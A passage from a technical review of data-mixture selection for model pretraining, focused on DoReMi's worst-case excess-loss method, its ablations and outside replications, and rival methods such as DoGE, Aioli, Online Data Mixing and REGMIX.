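| Dataset | Random | Highest raw loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 with wrong labels added | 85 | 28 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 54 | 42 | 61 |
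| CIFAR-100 with wrong labels added | 50 | 4 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M (web images with noisy labels) | 70 | 65 | 72 |

On clean CIFAR-10, selecting images by raw loss worked almost as well as selecting them by excess loss. With wrong labels, raw loss performed very badly, because mislabelled images have a high loss and the method kept selecting them. Their excess loss is small because the reference model can't predict random labels either, so its loss on those images is also high.

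The reference model didn't need to be very accurate. On Clothing-1M its accuracy was only 62%, compared with 72% for the model it helped to train. Identifying unpredictable examples seems to be easier than predicting the others well.

Single examples are an extreme case, since the worst tenth of a batch can consist largely of errors. A whole domain usually also contains learnable text, which dilutes the errors. *Rho-1* (2024) later applied the idea to individual tokens in language models, training only on those with the highest excess loss. Its reference model was trained on curated, high-quality text. A token typical of such text gets a low reference loss and therefore a high excess loss, so the choice of reference also reflects a preference about what the model should learn.

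### Removing the reference: ProMix

In November 2026, Sima, Xue and Guo ran a test with whole domains in robotics. In *ProMix*, they trained robot policies to imitate 9,500 recorded demonstrations in seven domains, such as opening doors and inserting pegs. As in DoReMi, they set the domain weights by comparing a small model's loss with that of a frozen reference, then trained a larger model on the resulting mixture.

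They also added an entropy term to the objective, which rewards spreading the weights over many domains. For fixed excess losses $e_i$, the best weights are then proportional to $\exp(e_i/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the term. They used $\lambda = 0.1$, so a domain whose excess loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight.

They then removed the reference and the entropy term one at a time. The last column below is the exponential of the entropy of the weights, which is 7 when the seven domains are weighted equally and 1 when a single domain has all the weight.

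| Mixture | Average success (%) | Worst domain (%) | Effective number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| Full method | 76.2 | 68.5 | 3.5 |
| No reference (raw loss) | 72.4 | 54.2 | 2.3 |
| No entropy term | 73.8 | 48.7 | 1.4 |

Without the reference, the weights moved towards noisy domains, and the worst domain's success rate fell by 14.3 points, even though the weight search ran for 50% more training steps. The weights collapsed most severely when the entropy term was removed but the reference was kept. Within about 25,000 steps nearly all the weight was on one domain, and the worst domain did slightly worse than with equal weights. Excess loss alone evidently doesn't stop the weights from collapsing. Sima and colleagues conclude that the reference determines which domains gain weight and the entropy term determines how concentrated the weights become.

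That division is a little uncertain, because removing the reference also changes the scale of the losses. In one of the paper's illustrations, a noisy domain has a raw loss of 0.90 and a learnable one has 0.60. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this gap gives the noisy domain 20 times the weight of the learnable one. Their excess losses are 0 and 0.10 respectively, which give the learnable domain only 2.7 times the weight of the noisy one. All versions that kept the entropy term used the same $\lambda$, and a larger value might have improved the raw-loss result somewhat.

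The raw worst case still beat equal weights by 4.0 points on average. Its 2.8-point advantage on the worst domain could easily be due to chance, since each domain had only about 200 trials across the five training runs. The 14.3-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

### When the reference model is poor

A real reference model has a reducible gap of its own, and this changes what the excess loss measures:

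$$L_g(\theta) - L_g(\text{ref}) = G_g(\theta) - G_g(\text{ref}).$$

Subtracting the reference model's loss removes each domain's entropy, as intended, but it also removes any reducible loss that the reference still has. This is harmless if that reducible loss is the same in every domain, because shifting all the excess losses equally doesn't affect the weights. It is a problem if the reducible loss is uneven, and we should expect it to be higher in rare domains, because the usual training mixture contains little data from them.

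In the earlier example with domains A and B, suppose A is rare. The reference model has a loss of 3.0 on A, one nat above the entropy, and 4.0 on B. The current model's losses are still 3.0 and 4.1, so its excess losses are 0 on A and 0.1 on B. After one update, A's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.475. If excess loss were measured against the true entropies, A's weight would have risen to 0.71. A has ten times as much room for improvement as B, but it loses weight because both models are equally bad at it.

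Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes supplied 80% of the data. Selection by excess loss chose somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did, because the reference model had a higher loss on them. This is sensible for their goal of average accuracy on similarly unbalanced data, but wrong for a worst-case objective. They warned that their method might neglect minority groups and suggested training the reference model on a balanced holdout set.

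Another drawback of using a single reference for all groups is that it pulls the solution towards itself, as Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*. Suppose the reference is as good as possible on one domain. No model can have a negative excess loss there, so the worst excess loss can't go below zero. A copy of the reference achieves zero, so doing better on the other domains doesn't improve the objective.

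The illustration by Sima and colleagues shows how this can happen during training. In the noisy domain, the reference model and the current model are both at the lowest possible loss, 0.90. In the learnable domain, the reference model has a loss of 0.50 and the current model 0.60, while the lowest possible loss is 0.20. At first the learnable domain has the higher excess loss and rightly gains weight. Once the current model's loss there falls below 0.50, however, its excess loss becomes negative, and the noisy domain is the worst case again even though the loss in the learnable domain could still fall by 0.30. At a loss of 0.40 in the learnable domain, the formula with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the noisy domain 2.7 times as much weight as the learnable one.

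Mo and colleagues avoid the common baseline by fitting a separate model to each group, and tried this on kidney-transplant data from hundreds of centres. Minimax regret uses the same standard. It can fail in the opposite direction, because a large network can memorise a small domain, which makes the best training loss there look close to zero and overstates the room for improvement. Słowik and Bottou recommend measuring the specialised model on held-out data where there is enough of it. They also suggest training it with some data from the other groups, in whatever proportion works best on that group. Retraining a single reference on better domain weights takes less compute. Xie and colleagues do this in a repeated version of DoReMi, and they list the choice of reference among the things that can change its result.

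### Clipping at zero

A smaller technical choice in DoReMi may let noise back in. Xie and colleagues compute the excess loss for each token and clip negative values to zero before averaging over the domain, because the group DRO optimiser requires non-negative losses. The clipped values affect only the domain weights, but DoReMi's purpose is to produce those weights.

Clipping is a problem because it removes the cases where the proxy model happens to do better than the reference and keeps those where it does worse. Suppose the two models are equally good on domain C on average, but the proxy is 0.4 nats better on half of the tokens and 0.4 nats worse on the other half. On domain D, the proxy is 0.15 nats worse on every token.

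| | Domain C | Domain D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean excess loss | 0 | 0.15 |
| Mean after clipping each token | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Clipping makes C gain weight instead of D, although there is nothing to gain on C relative to the reference. More generally, if the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, the clipped average is about $0.4s$. The effect therefore grows as the two models disagree more, and they probably disagree most on text that neither can predict well. If so, clipping brings back a mild form of the bias that the reference was meant to remove.

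The problem looks avoidable. Averaging over the domain before clipping would cancel most of the token-level noise. Another way is to add the same constant to every domain's average excess loss, which makes them all non-negative without changing the normalised weights. ProMix allows negative values, and its exponential update still produces valid weights.

### When raw loss is still the right measure

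Excess loss treats a group as well served once the model does as well as the reference, but the people in that group may disagree. Słowik and Bottou discuss voice assistants that struggle with some accents. Speakers who are often misunderstood stop using the product and supply no more data, so the next version may be even worse for their accent. These speakers are still poorly served even if a specialised model trained on the same scarce recordings would have made as many mistakes.

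Here the absolute error rate matters, and subtracting the best attainable error would hide the problem. But reweighting can't solve it. If a model specialised in one accent is still unacceptable, a model that also has to handle the others is unlikely to do better with the same architecture and data. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend first checking the best attainable result for each group. If it isn't good enough, using DRO is pointless until someone finds out why, and the fix may be more data or a different model. This suggests using raw performance to decide whether a group needs help, and excess loss to divide the training effort once the attainable results are acceptable.

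Training on the raw loss is reasonable when the groups have similar irreducible losses, as Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge. It then gives much the same ranking as using a reference, without the extra work and possible errors. In one of Słowik and Bottou's examples, a simple classifier is right on 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority group. Training on the raw worst case changes these figures to 83% and 82%. Whether the minority's 24-point gain justifies the majority's 14-point loss depends on what people will accept.

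The case for raw loss is weaker in pretraining. Users notice a speech recogniser's errors, but a high next-token loss may only mean that a kind of text is full of names and numbers. With human preferences, the cause of a high loss is harder to identify, since it can come from raters who disagree with one another or from a model that has not learned their preferences.

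## DoReMi, 2023: choosing a pretraining mixture by worst-case excess loss

DoReMi (Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization) uses worst-case excess loss to choose the mixture of text for training a large language model. Xie and colleagues at Google and Stanford developed it in 2023. At the time, developers either set domain weights (the share of training text drawn from each source) by intuition, as in The Pile, or tuned them on the tasks they wanted the model to do well. Tuning could require training thousands of models, and the resulting weights might suit only those tasks. DoReMi sets the weights using two small training runs, without needing a list of tasks.

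### Three steps

DoReMi first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way on an initial mixture, such as The Pile's default. It then trains a proxy model of the same size by group DRO, using excess loss because raw loss would favour the noisiest domains. The domain weights change throughout this run, and DoReMi averages them. Finally, it trains the main model, which can be 30 times larger, on text sampled according to the averaged weights.

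Oren and colleagues had used worst-case training to get a robust model, whereas Xie and colleagues discard the robust model and keep only the domain weights learned while training it. The main model then minimises the ordinary average loss, rather than a worst-case loss, on a new mixture set by those weights. Sagawa and colleagues had shown by counterexample that weights from a group DRO run needn't make a newly trained network robust, so the case for DoReMi rests on its experiments.

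### The algorithm line by line

The proxy model starts with random parameters and a weight of $1/k$ on each of the $k$ domains. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch in which every domain is equally likely, whatever the reference model's mixture was.
2. On every token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's and replace negative results with zero. Average over the tokens from domain $i$ to get its excess loss $\lambda_i$.
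3. Multiply each weight by the exponential of its excess loss, $\alpha'_i = \alpha_i \exp(\eta\lambda_i)$, with a step size $\eta$ of 1.
4. Rescale the weights to sum to one, then mix in a small share $c$ of equal weights: $\alpha_i = (1-c)\,\alpha'_i / \sum_j \alpha'_j + c/k$.
5. Take a gradient step on the proxy's parameters, with each domain's loss multiplied by its new weight.

After the last step, the algorithm returns the average of the weights over all steps.

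The smoothing in line 4 keeps every weight above zero. Without it, the weight of a domain that fell behind early could shrink so far that thousands of steps wouldn't bring it back. Xie and colleagues set $c$ to 0.001 in the conference version and 0.0001 in another version, and they report in both that they didn't tune $c$ or $\eta$ extensively. The value of $c$ can matter. If the excess loss of one of 22 domains stays 0.01 nats above that of all the others, that domain ends up with about 90% of the weight when $c$ is 0.001 and 99% when $c$ is 0.0001. (In a real run, the proxy would get better at a domain with so much weight, and the gap would close.) A small but lasting lead in excess loss can therefore give a domain most of the weight, so the weights don't measure how much room for improvement each domain has.

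Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't strictly optimise the worst-case objective because of the clipping in line 2, but they say clipping is rarely needed in practice. The second claim is a little surprising, since two models of the same size should each have lower loss than the other on many individual tokens.

At the start of the run, the untrained model gives all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its loss is about 12.5 nats in every domain. Excess loss is this loss minus the reference model's loss, so it is highest in the domains where the reference model does best. If the reference model's losses on two domains are 1.5 and 2.5, the easier domain's weight grows by a factor of $e$ relative to the other's at every step, or by a factor of about 148 over five steps. This may be why some domains had very high weights early on and lost them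 within 50,000 steps.

These early weights affect the average more in a short run. A domain with a weight of 0.5 for the first 50,000 steps and 0.1 afterwards has an average weight of 0.2 over 200,000 steps but 0.3 over 100,000. Xie and colleagues note that a smaller compute budget may require drastically different weights.

DoReMi subtracts the reference model's losses from the proxy's, so by Słowik and Bottou's theorem, a reference model at a local minimum would already be a local solution to the worst-case problem. The new weights therefore probably depend a good deal on the proxy's path through training and on the fact that neither model has reached a minimum.

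### The experiment on The Pile

Xie and colleagues used a reference model and a proxy model with 280 million parameters each, and a main model with 8 billion. They trained every model for 200,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 105 billion tokens per model. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute needed to train the main one. The baseline was another 8B model trained on The Pile's default weights.

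They tested both models on five tasks, with one worked example in each prompt and credit only for an exact match. The accuracies (in per cent) were:

| Task | Default weights | DoReMi weights |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 20.1 | 29.2 |
| NaturalQuestions (questions typed into a search engine) | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a given passage) | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 24.6 | 34.9 |
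| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Average | 20.0 | 26.6 |

Average accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and the DoReMi model reached the baseline's final accuracy within 75,000 steps, 2.6 times faster. In a blog post, Xie and colleagues estimate that a $10 million training run could be matched for $3.8 million. That estimate leaves out the search for the weights, which adds 8% of the original cost and brings the total to $4.6 million.

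Perplexity fell in all 22 domains. The mean loss over domains dropped from 1.64 to 1.40 nats per token, and the loss on the worst domain from 1.71 to 1.46.

The choice of tasks probably helped DoReMi's results. Three of the five tasks test factual recall, and none covers programming, mathematics or medical research, although the new mixture gave much less weight to text of these kinds. For such text, perplexity is the only evidence that the new mixture did no harm.

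### Where the weight went

Here are the weights of ten of the 22 domains, in per cent. The last column comes from a run with 1B-parameter proxy and reference models:

| Domain | Default | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages linked on Reddit) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
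| PubMed Central | 10.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ArXiv | 10.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| StackExchange | 9.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GitHub | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy papers) | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

With the 280M proxy, the two web domains went from 24% of the mixture to 71%.

All eight domains with a default weight below 1% gained weight relative to that default, while among the fourteen larger domains only Pile-CC did. These gains don't necessarily show that the algorithm helps neglected domains, because it starts from equal weights of 4.5%, and 18 of the 22 domains lost weight from there. The Enron emails, for instance, ended at 0.7%, above their default of 0.3% but far below 4.5%. This fits the earlier worry that a reference model does badly on rare domains and so makes their excess loss look small.

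The percentages are also easy to misread because they are shares of examples, each up to 1,024 tokens long. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the dataset, measures weights in bytes and gives the Enron emails 0.14% rather than the 0.30% in DoReMi, probably because DoReMi counts a short email as a whole example. Using the published weights as shares of bytes or tokens will therefore produce a somewhat different mixture.

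### How a domain can improve with less data

The share of ArXiv papers fell 29-fold, yet the main model's loss on them dropped from 1.64 to 1.38. Xie and colleagues explain such results by entropy. Text with very low entropy takes few examples to learn. Text with very high entropy is close to random noise, which is roughly what an untrained model already predicts. A mixture can therefore neglect both kinds at little cost and give their share to domains of medium entropy, and some of what the model learns there carries over to the rest. (The conference version presents this as one hypothesis.)

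They illustrate the idea with a toy language of three words and three domains. Domain 1 always produces the first word, domain 2 produces the three words with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and domain 3 produces them equally often. The model keeps a separate estimate for each domain. It starts with equal probabilities, which count as much as one observation. After $n$ examples from a domain, the expected squared error of its estimate is

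$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $H = \sum_x p(x)(1-p(x))$ measures how random the domain is, and $\Delta$ is the squared error of the initial guess. With 500 examples to share out, DoReMi chose weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. The formula then gives these errors, multiplied by 1,000:

| | $H$ | $\Delta$ | Error with equal weights | Error with DoReMi weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
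| Domain 2 | 0.46 | 0.207 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Domain 3 | 0.667 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

All three errors fall because the initial guess is exactly right for domain 3, so examples from it only add noise. The Pile contains no such domain. Guessing uniformly over 256,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.5 nats per token, whereas the baseline model's highest loss on any domain was 1.71.

Another model's losses only partly fit the entropy explanation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports the losses of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on most of The Pile's domains in bits per byte, which are a rough guide to the domains' entropy. Court rulings (0.476) and patents (0.526) are easy to predict, and DoReMi cut the weights of both. It also cut the weight of a set of generated mathematics problems, the hardest domain to predict (1.111). But ArXiv, PhilPapers and Pile-CC have similar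 losses (0.627, 0.656 and 0.667), and DoReMi cut ArXiv's weight 29-fold while raising PhilPapers' tenfold and Pile-CC's fivefold.

That leaves transfer between domains as the main candidate explanation. The nine domains that gained weight and the thirteen that lost it improved by the same average amount, 0.24 nats. If the amount of text from a domain mattered much for the loss on that domain, the first group should have improved more. Either the main model learned most of what it needed to predict ArXiv papers from other text, largely web pages, or something else improved the whole run.

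The losses are also oddly uniform. The baseline model's loss per token is between 1.58 and 1.71 in all 22 domains, whereas Chinchilla's loss per byte is twice as high on Pile-CC as on GitHub. The difference in units could explain this only if a token of code were about twice as long as a token of web text. So the perplexity results call for some caution.

### Ablations

To find out which part of the excess loss matters, Xie and colleagues ran the search with each half of it alone. Using only the proxy's loss favours the hardest domains, and using only the negative of the reference model's loss favours the easiest. They then trained 280M main models on the resulting weights:

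| Weights | Mean loss | Loss on worst domain | Domains better than with default weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.32 | 2.39 | – |
| DoReMi | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 |
| Proxy's loss only | 2.62 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Reference model's loss only | 4.18 | 4.27 | 0 |

The version that uses only the proxy's loss is group DRO on the raw loss. It was supposed to lower the worst domain's loss but raised it from 2.39 to 2.66. The version that uses only the reference model's loss did far worse. The reference model doesn't change during the search, so a domain's score doesn't fall as the proxy gets better at it, and weight can keep accumulating on the easiest domain.

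This is good evidence that a worst-case search needs the subtraction in excess loss, but it isn't evidence that choosing a mixture needs a worst-case search, because the two failed versions also used one.

### The trouble with a larger proxy

One would expect a larger proxy to give better weights for an 8B model, because it is closer to the main model in size. Up to 280M this was true:

| Size of proxy and reference models | Average accuracy of 8B model (%) | Mean loss of 8B model |
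|---|---|---|
| None (default weights) | 20.0 | 1.64 |
| 70M | 21.1 | 1.53 |
| 150M | 22.5 | 1.52 |
| 280M | 26.6 | 1.40 |
| 1B | 22.4 | 1.54 |

The gain of 6.5 points is the best of four results, and the other three are between 1.1 and 2.5 points. On SQuADv2, the weights from the 70M and 1B proxies did worse than the default. Xie and colleagues conclude that DoReMi is robust to the size of the proxy, which is fair in that every size helped on average. But a developer who had chosen the 1B proxy would have gained about a third as much, and the search would have used over a quarter of the main model's compute.

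The 1B proxy also produced a very different mixture. OpenWebText2 replaced Pile-CC as the largest domain, and PubMed Abstracts received 14.6% instead of 1.1%. Turning the 280M weights into the 1B weights would require moving 57% of the mixture between domains, compared with 31% when starting from the default weights. Xie and colleagues suggest that there may be several local minima. The two web domains may be partly interchangeable, but that wouldn't explain the change in medical abstracts.

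The 1B proxy had a mean loss of 2.02, against 1.87 for a 1B model trained on the default domain weights, and it did worse than that baseline in all 22 domains. The 510M and 760M proxies also did worse than the baseline in every domain, while the 280M proxy did better in 19. A copy of the reference model would have had zero excess loss in every domain, so the optimiser evidently ended far from a solution. Even so, a new 1B model trained on the proxy's domain weights had a mean loss of 1.83, slightly better than the baseline.

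Xie and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how the proxy uses its weights. A batch of 512 examples has about 23 from each domain, and the algorithm multiplies their losses by the domain weights. Pile-CC has a weight of 0.61, so about 23 web pages account for most of the update. If all examples are equally noisy, the domain weights from the 280M proxy make the gradient about as noisy as one from 60 examples. The main model avoids this because its batches contain about 310 examples from Pile-CC, and all examples count equally. They suggest that a group DRO optimiser that resamples the data might work better for large proxies.

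The paper also tests DoReMi with all three models the same size, which saves no compute but removes the question of whether a mixture found with a small model suits a larger one. Averaged over four sizes from 280M to 1B, accuracy rose by about 2 points and the models reached the baseline's accuracy four times faster. The accuracy gain didn't shrink with size, but the perplexity gain did. Mean loss fell by 0.19 at 280M but only by 0.02 to 0.04 at the three larger sizes, where 15 to 19 domains improved. The 280M search seems to have found an unusually good mixture, and it is hard to tell how much of that was luck.

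Xie and colleagues leave open why weights from a small model should suit a much larger one. The transfer has also worked for robot policies. Sima and colleagues used weights from a 15M-parameter proxy to train policies at three sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, and improved on equal weights by 7.3 to 11.4% across all three.

### Iterated DoReMi on the GLaM data

The second dataset was the training text of GLaM, an earlier Google language model. GLaM's developers had tuned its domain weights using results on downstream tasks, including tasks in the DoReMi evaluation, so those weights were a demanding baseline. Xie and colleagues started from equal weights and trained for 300,000 steps.

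Because the result depends on the reference model, they repeated the search. Iterated DoReMi trains each new reference model on the weights from the previous round, and stops when no weight changes by more than 0.001. On this dataset it took three rounds, and the third gave almost the same weights as the second:

| Domain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Tuned on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
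| Conversations | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Forums | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| News | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The paper reports eight domains but lists only these six, whose weights add up to one. To match the tuned weights, 27% of the round 1 mixture would have to move to other domains, compared with only 10% of the round 2 mixture. An 8B model trained on the round 2 weights was about as accurate as one trained on the tuned weights. This may be the paper's most impressive result, since the search used no information about the tasks. With a 280M main model, however, the round 2 weights did slightly worse than the round 1 weights.

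After one round of DoReMi, the 8B model was only about as accurate as a model trained on equal weights, in the only comparison of the two at that size. Xie and colleagues think DoReMi may have had less effect here than on The Pile because there were fewer domains. They expect finer domains to help, but warn that with very fine domains, the worst-case objective could put all the weight on a small set of examples. The baselines also differed, because on The Pile they compared DoReMi with weights that people had set by rules of thumb and didn't try equal weights (stratified sampling).

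The published weights for The Pile also depended on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that the published weights were slightly worse than the default with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but weights recomputed for that vocabulary were better.

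## Did the gains hold? Tests and rival mixing methods, 2023 to 2026

Some outside researchers tested DoReMi by running the search again on their own data. Others trained a model on the weights that Xie and colleagues had published for the original tokenizer and domains. Because the weights depend on the tokenizer, a bad result with the published weights is only weak evidence against the method.

### New searches

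Albalak and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of The Pile. Compared with the default weights, the published weights raised average test perplexity by 0.7%, while the recomputed weights lowered it by 2.6%, a reduction in loss of about 0.026 nats per token. Xie and colleagues had reported a reduction of 0.24 nats for their 8B model, but only 0.02 to 0.04 in most of their runs with three models of equal size, so the outside result agrees with their smaller figures. The recomputed weights gave the highest perplexity of all the mixtures compared on only two of the 22 domains, while the default weights did so on seven, which is roughly the improvement a worst-case method should produce.

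The length of the search matters too. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, ran DoReMi on SlimPajama, a cleaned public corpus with seven domains. They used reference and proxy models of 82 million parameters, once for 10,000 steps and once for 50,000, and then trained models of 684 million parameters on the resulting weights:

| | Equal weights | DoReMi, 10,000 steps | DoReMi, 50,000 steps | DoGE, 10,000 steps |
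|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity | 16.5 | 17.2 | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Perplexity on worst domain | 49.1 | 56.1 | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| Domains better than with equal weights | – | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy on six reasoning tasks (%) | 50.6 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 52.3 |

Compared with no search, the short search made the model worse and the long search made it better. The two searches assigned about 28% of the mixture to different domains. These results fit the earlier concern that averaging over a short DoReMi run gives too much weight to the first steps, when the proxy model has barely been trained.

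The last column is a rival method with a different aim. DoGE (domain reweighting with generalization estimation) tries to lower the average loss over all domains, and it needs a proxy model but no reference model. At each step it computes a score for every domain $j$,

$$W_j = \Big\langle \nabla L_j(\theta),\; \sum_i \nabla L_i(\theta) \Big\rangle,$$

the inner product of that domain's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. A small training step of size $\eta$ on domain $j$ lowers the total loss by about $\eta W_j$, so a high score means that text from $j$ helps the model on many domains at once. DoGE then multiplies each weight by the exponential of its score and rescales, much as group DRO does with losses.

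DoGE had the better average and the long DoReMi search had the better worst domain, as one would hope from methods that target the average and the worst case, respectively. The difference in the averages is small, though. Fan and colleagues average the losses and then convert the result to a perplexity. Averaging the seven perplexities directly reverses the order, giving 22.6 for DoReMi and 22.8 for DoGE. DoGE's clearer advantage is that it used a fifth as many steps.

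### Equal weights are hard to beat

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, compared DoReMi with stratified sampling on SlimPajama, using the whole corpus and five small subsets of its domains. They ran a new DoReMi search for each and trained models of 160 million parameters. The table gives the average test perplexity with equal weights and the change that DoReMi brought (a minus sign is an improvement):

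| Domains in the mixture | Equal weights | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| GitHub, C4 (web pages) | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| CommonCrawl (web pages), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven domains | 26.4 | +0.7 |

None of the five existing methods tested, including DoReMi and a plain grid search over ten full training runs, beat equal weights on all six mixtures. DoGE beat them on only one.

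This finding comes from tiny runs. Judging by the batch size and number of steps, the runs on small mixtures used about 82 million tokens and the run on the full one about 655 million, which is under 1% of what Xie and colleagues gave each of their models. The score also counts every domain equally, which suits equal weights. Fan and colleagues found that both DoGE and the long DoReMi search beat equal weights when a larger model was trained on the full corpus. The results seem to show that a mixing method needs stratified sampling as a baseline, and that nobody should expect a short search to beat it. They don't establish that equal weights are as good as any other mixture in a large run.

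DoReMi lost on every mixture that combined GitHub with web pages and won on every mixture without them. In the short search by Fan and colleagues, also, only GitHub and Wikipedia improved, while perplexity on C4 rose from 49 to 56. Code is easy to predict, so DoReMi's early bias towards easy domains probably gives code too much weight. This can't be the whole explanation, because the damage on the two small mixtures with GitHub shrank when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with much shorter searches. Perplexity was 37.8 instead of 41.3 on one mixture and 42.7 instead of 48.5 on the other.

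Online Data Mixing, the method that Albalak and colleagues proposed, may itself owe something to equal weights. It has no proxy model and changes the mixture while the main model trains. Each domain is an arm of a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty, and the reward for choosing a domain is the model's raw loss on it. With $K$ domains, the weights at step $t$ are

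$$\pi_t(i) = (1-K\varepsilon_t)\,\frac{\exp(\varepsilon_{t-1}\hat R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\varepsilon_{t-1}\hat R_j)} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \min\Big\{\frac1K, \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{K t}}\Big\},$$

where $\hat R_i$ is a moving average of the domain's loss divided by its current weight.

Although the reward is the raw loss, the weights don't collapse onto the hardest domain, because the exponent contains a recent average instead of a sum that grows with every step, the factor $\varepsilon$ shrinks over time, and dividing by the weight raises the score of rarely sampled domains. The final mixture was closer to equal weights than The Pile's default is. Validation perplexity, averaged equally over the 22 domains, was 4.8% lower than with the default weights and 2.4% lower than with the recomputed DoReMi weights. The comparison included no model trained on equal weights from the start,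 so it's hard to say how much the bandit contributed.

### DoReMi as a way to lower the average

Chen and colleagues also found a single formula that covers several of these methods. Suppose that over the next stretch of training, each domain's loss falls in proportion to the domain weights:

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^{t} - \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j^{t}.$$

The number $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on domain $j$ helps the model on domain $i$. To lower the *sum* of the losses, one should give more weight to any domain that helps a lot in total, and the multiplicative version of this is

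$$p_j^{t+1} \propto p_j^{t} \exp\Big(\eta \sum_i A_{ij}\Big).$$

The methods differ in what they put into $A$. DoGE uses inner products of gradients. DoReMi puts each domain's excess loss, clipped at zero, on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The sum in the exponent then has a single term, so the rule becomes DoReMi's weight update, apart from the smoothing.

Greedily minimising the average loss produces the same updates as DoReMi, and so the same mixture, if one assumes that text from a domain helps only that domain and does so in proportion to its excess loss. A good DoReMi mixture therefore does not prove that the worst-case objective was needed. The assumption looks doubtful, though, because the 8B model seems to have learned a lot about ArXiv papers from text in other domains.

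To check the assumptions, Chen and colleagues took partly trained models, continued training them on many different mixtures, and measured how each domain's loss changed. The linear formula explained about 95% of the variation. The values existing methods used for $A$ were often far from the measured ones, and methods with more accurate values tended to beat equal weights by more, though the relationship was moderate ($R^2 = 0.49$). Their method, Aioli, estimates $A$ during the main run by training briefly on one domain-heavy mixture after another. It beat equal weights on all six mixtures without extra training runs, by an average of 0.27 points of perplexity, or about 1%. Even a method that gets the interactions roughly right therefore gained little at this scale.

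### Noisy weights in a single pass

In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) show that DoReMi's weights fluctuate sharply throughout the search. They attribute this to how pretraining uses data. A large run normally uses each text only once, so each measurement of a domain's loss comes from a few new examples and is noisy. DoReMi then exponentiates these measurements to update its weights.

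The errors can add up. Suppose chance shifts the gap between two domains' excess losses by about 0.05 nats at each step, sometimes up and sometimes down. If nothing pulls the weights back, after 400 steps the gap between the logarithms of the two weights will typically have drifted by $0.05 \times \sqrt{400} = 1$. That is enough to make one weight 2.7 times too large relative to the other. Averaging over a long run removes much of this noise, at the price of a long run. (Training that repeats its data has noisy batches as well, so the small number of examples per domain is probably at least as important as the single pass.)

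Yuan and colleagues replace the single list of weights with a probability distribution over mixtures. A small network uses the current losses of all the domains to set the distribution's parameters, and the training batch follows a mixture drawn from it. A penalty keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow. Without the probabilistic part, the weights jumped around and ended up almost entirely on Pile-CC, The Pile's general web pages.

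That comparison isn't a clean test of noise in DoReMi, because the new method also has a different objective, which is to lower the loss on held-out Pile-CC text rather than a worst-case loss. They also compared sampling text according to the weights with sampling equally and multiplying the losses by the weights, as DoReMi's proxy does. Sampling by weight gave a clearly lower validation loss. This supports Xie and colleagues' suspicion that reweighting the losses causes the problems in large proxy models.

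### Predicting the result of a mixture

The developers of GPT-3 and Llama 2 set their mixtures by hand, as Yuan and colleagues recount. An alternative to both hand-tuning and a DoReMi search is to train many very small models on different mixtures and learn to predict the outcome. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *REGMIX*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures and train a model with 1 million parameters on each, for 1 billion tokens.
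2. Fit a regression that predicts a chosen loss from the domain weights. Decision trees worked better than a straight line.
3. Predict the loss for a very large number of new mixtures, which takes seconds, and average the 100 best.
4. Train the large model on that average.

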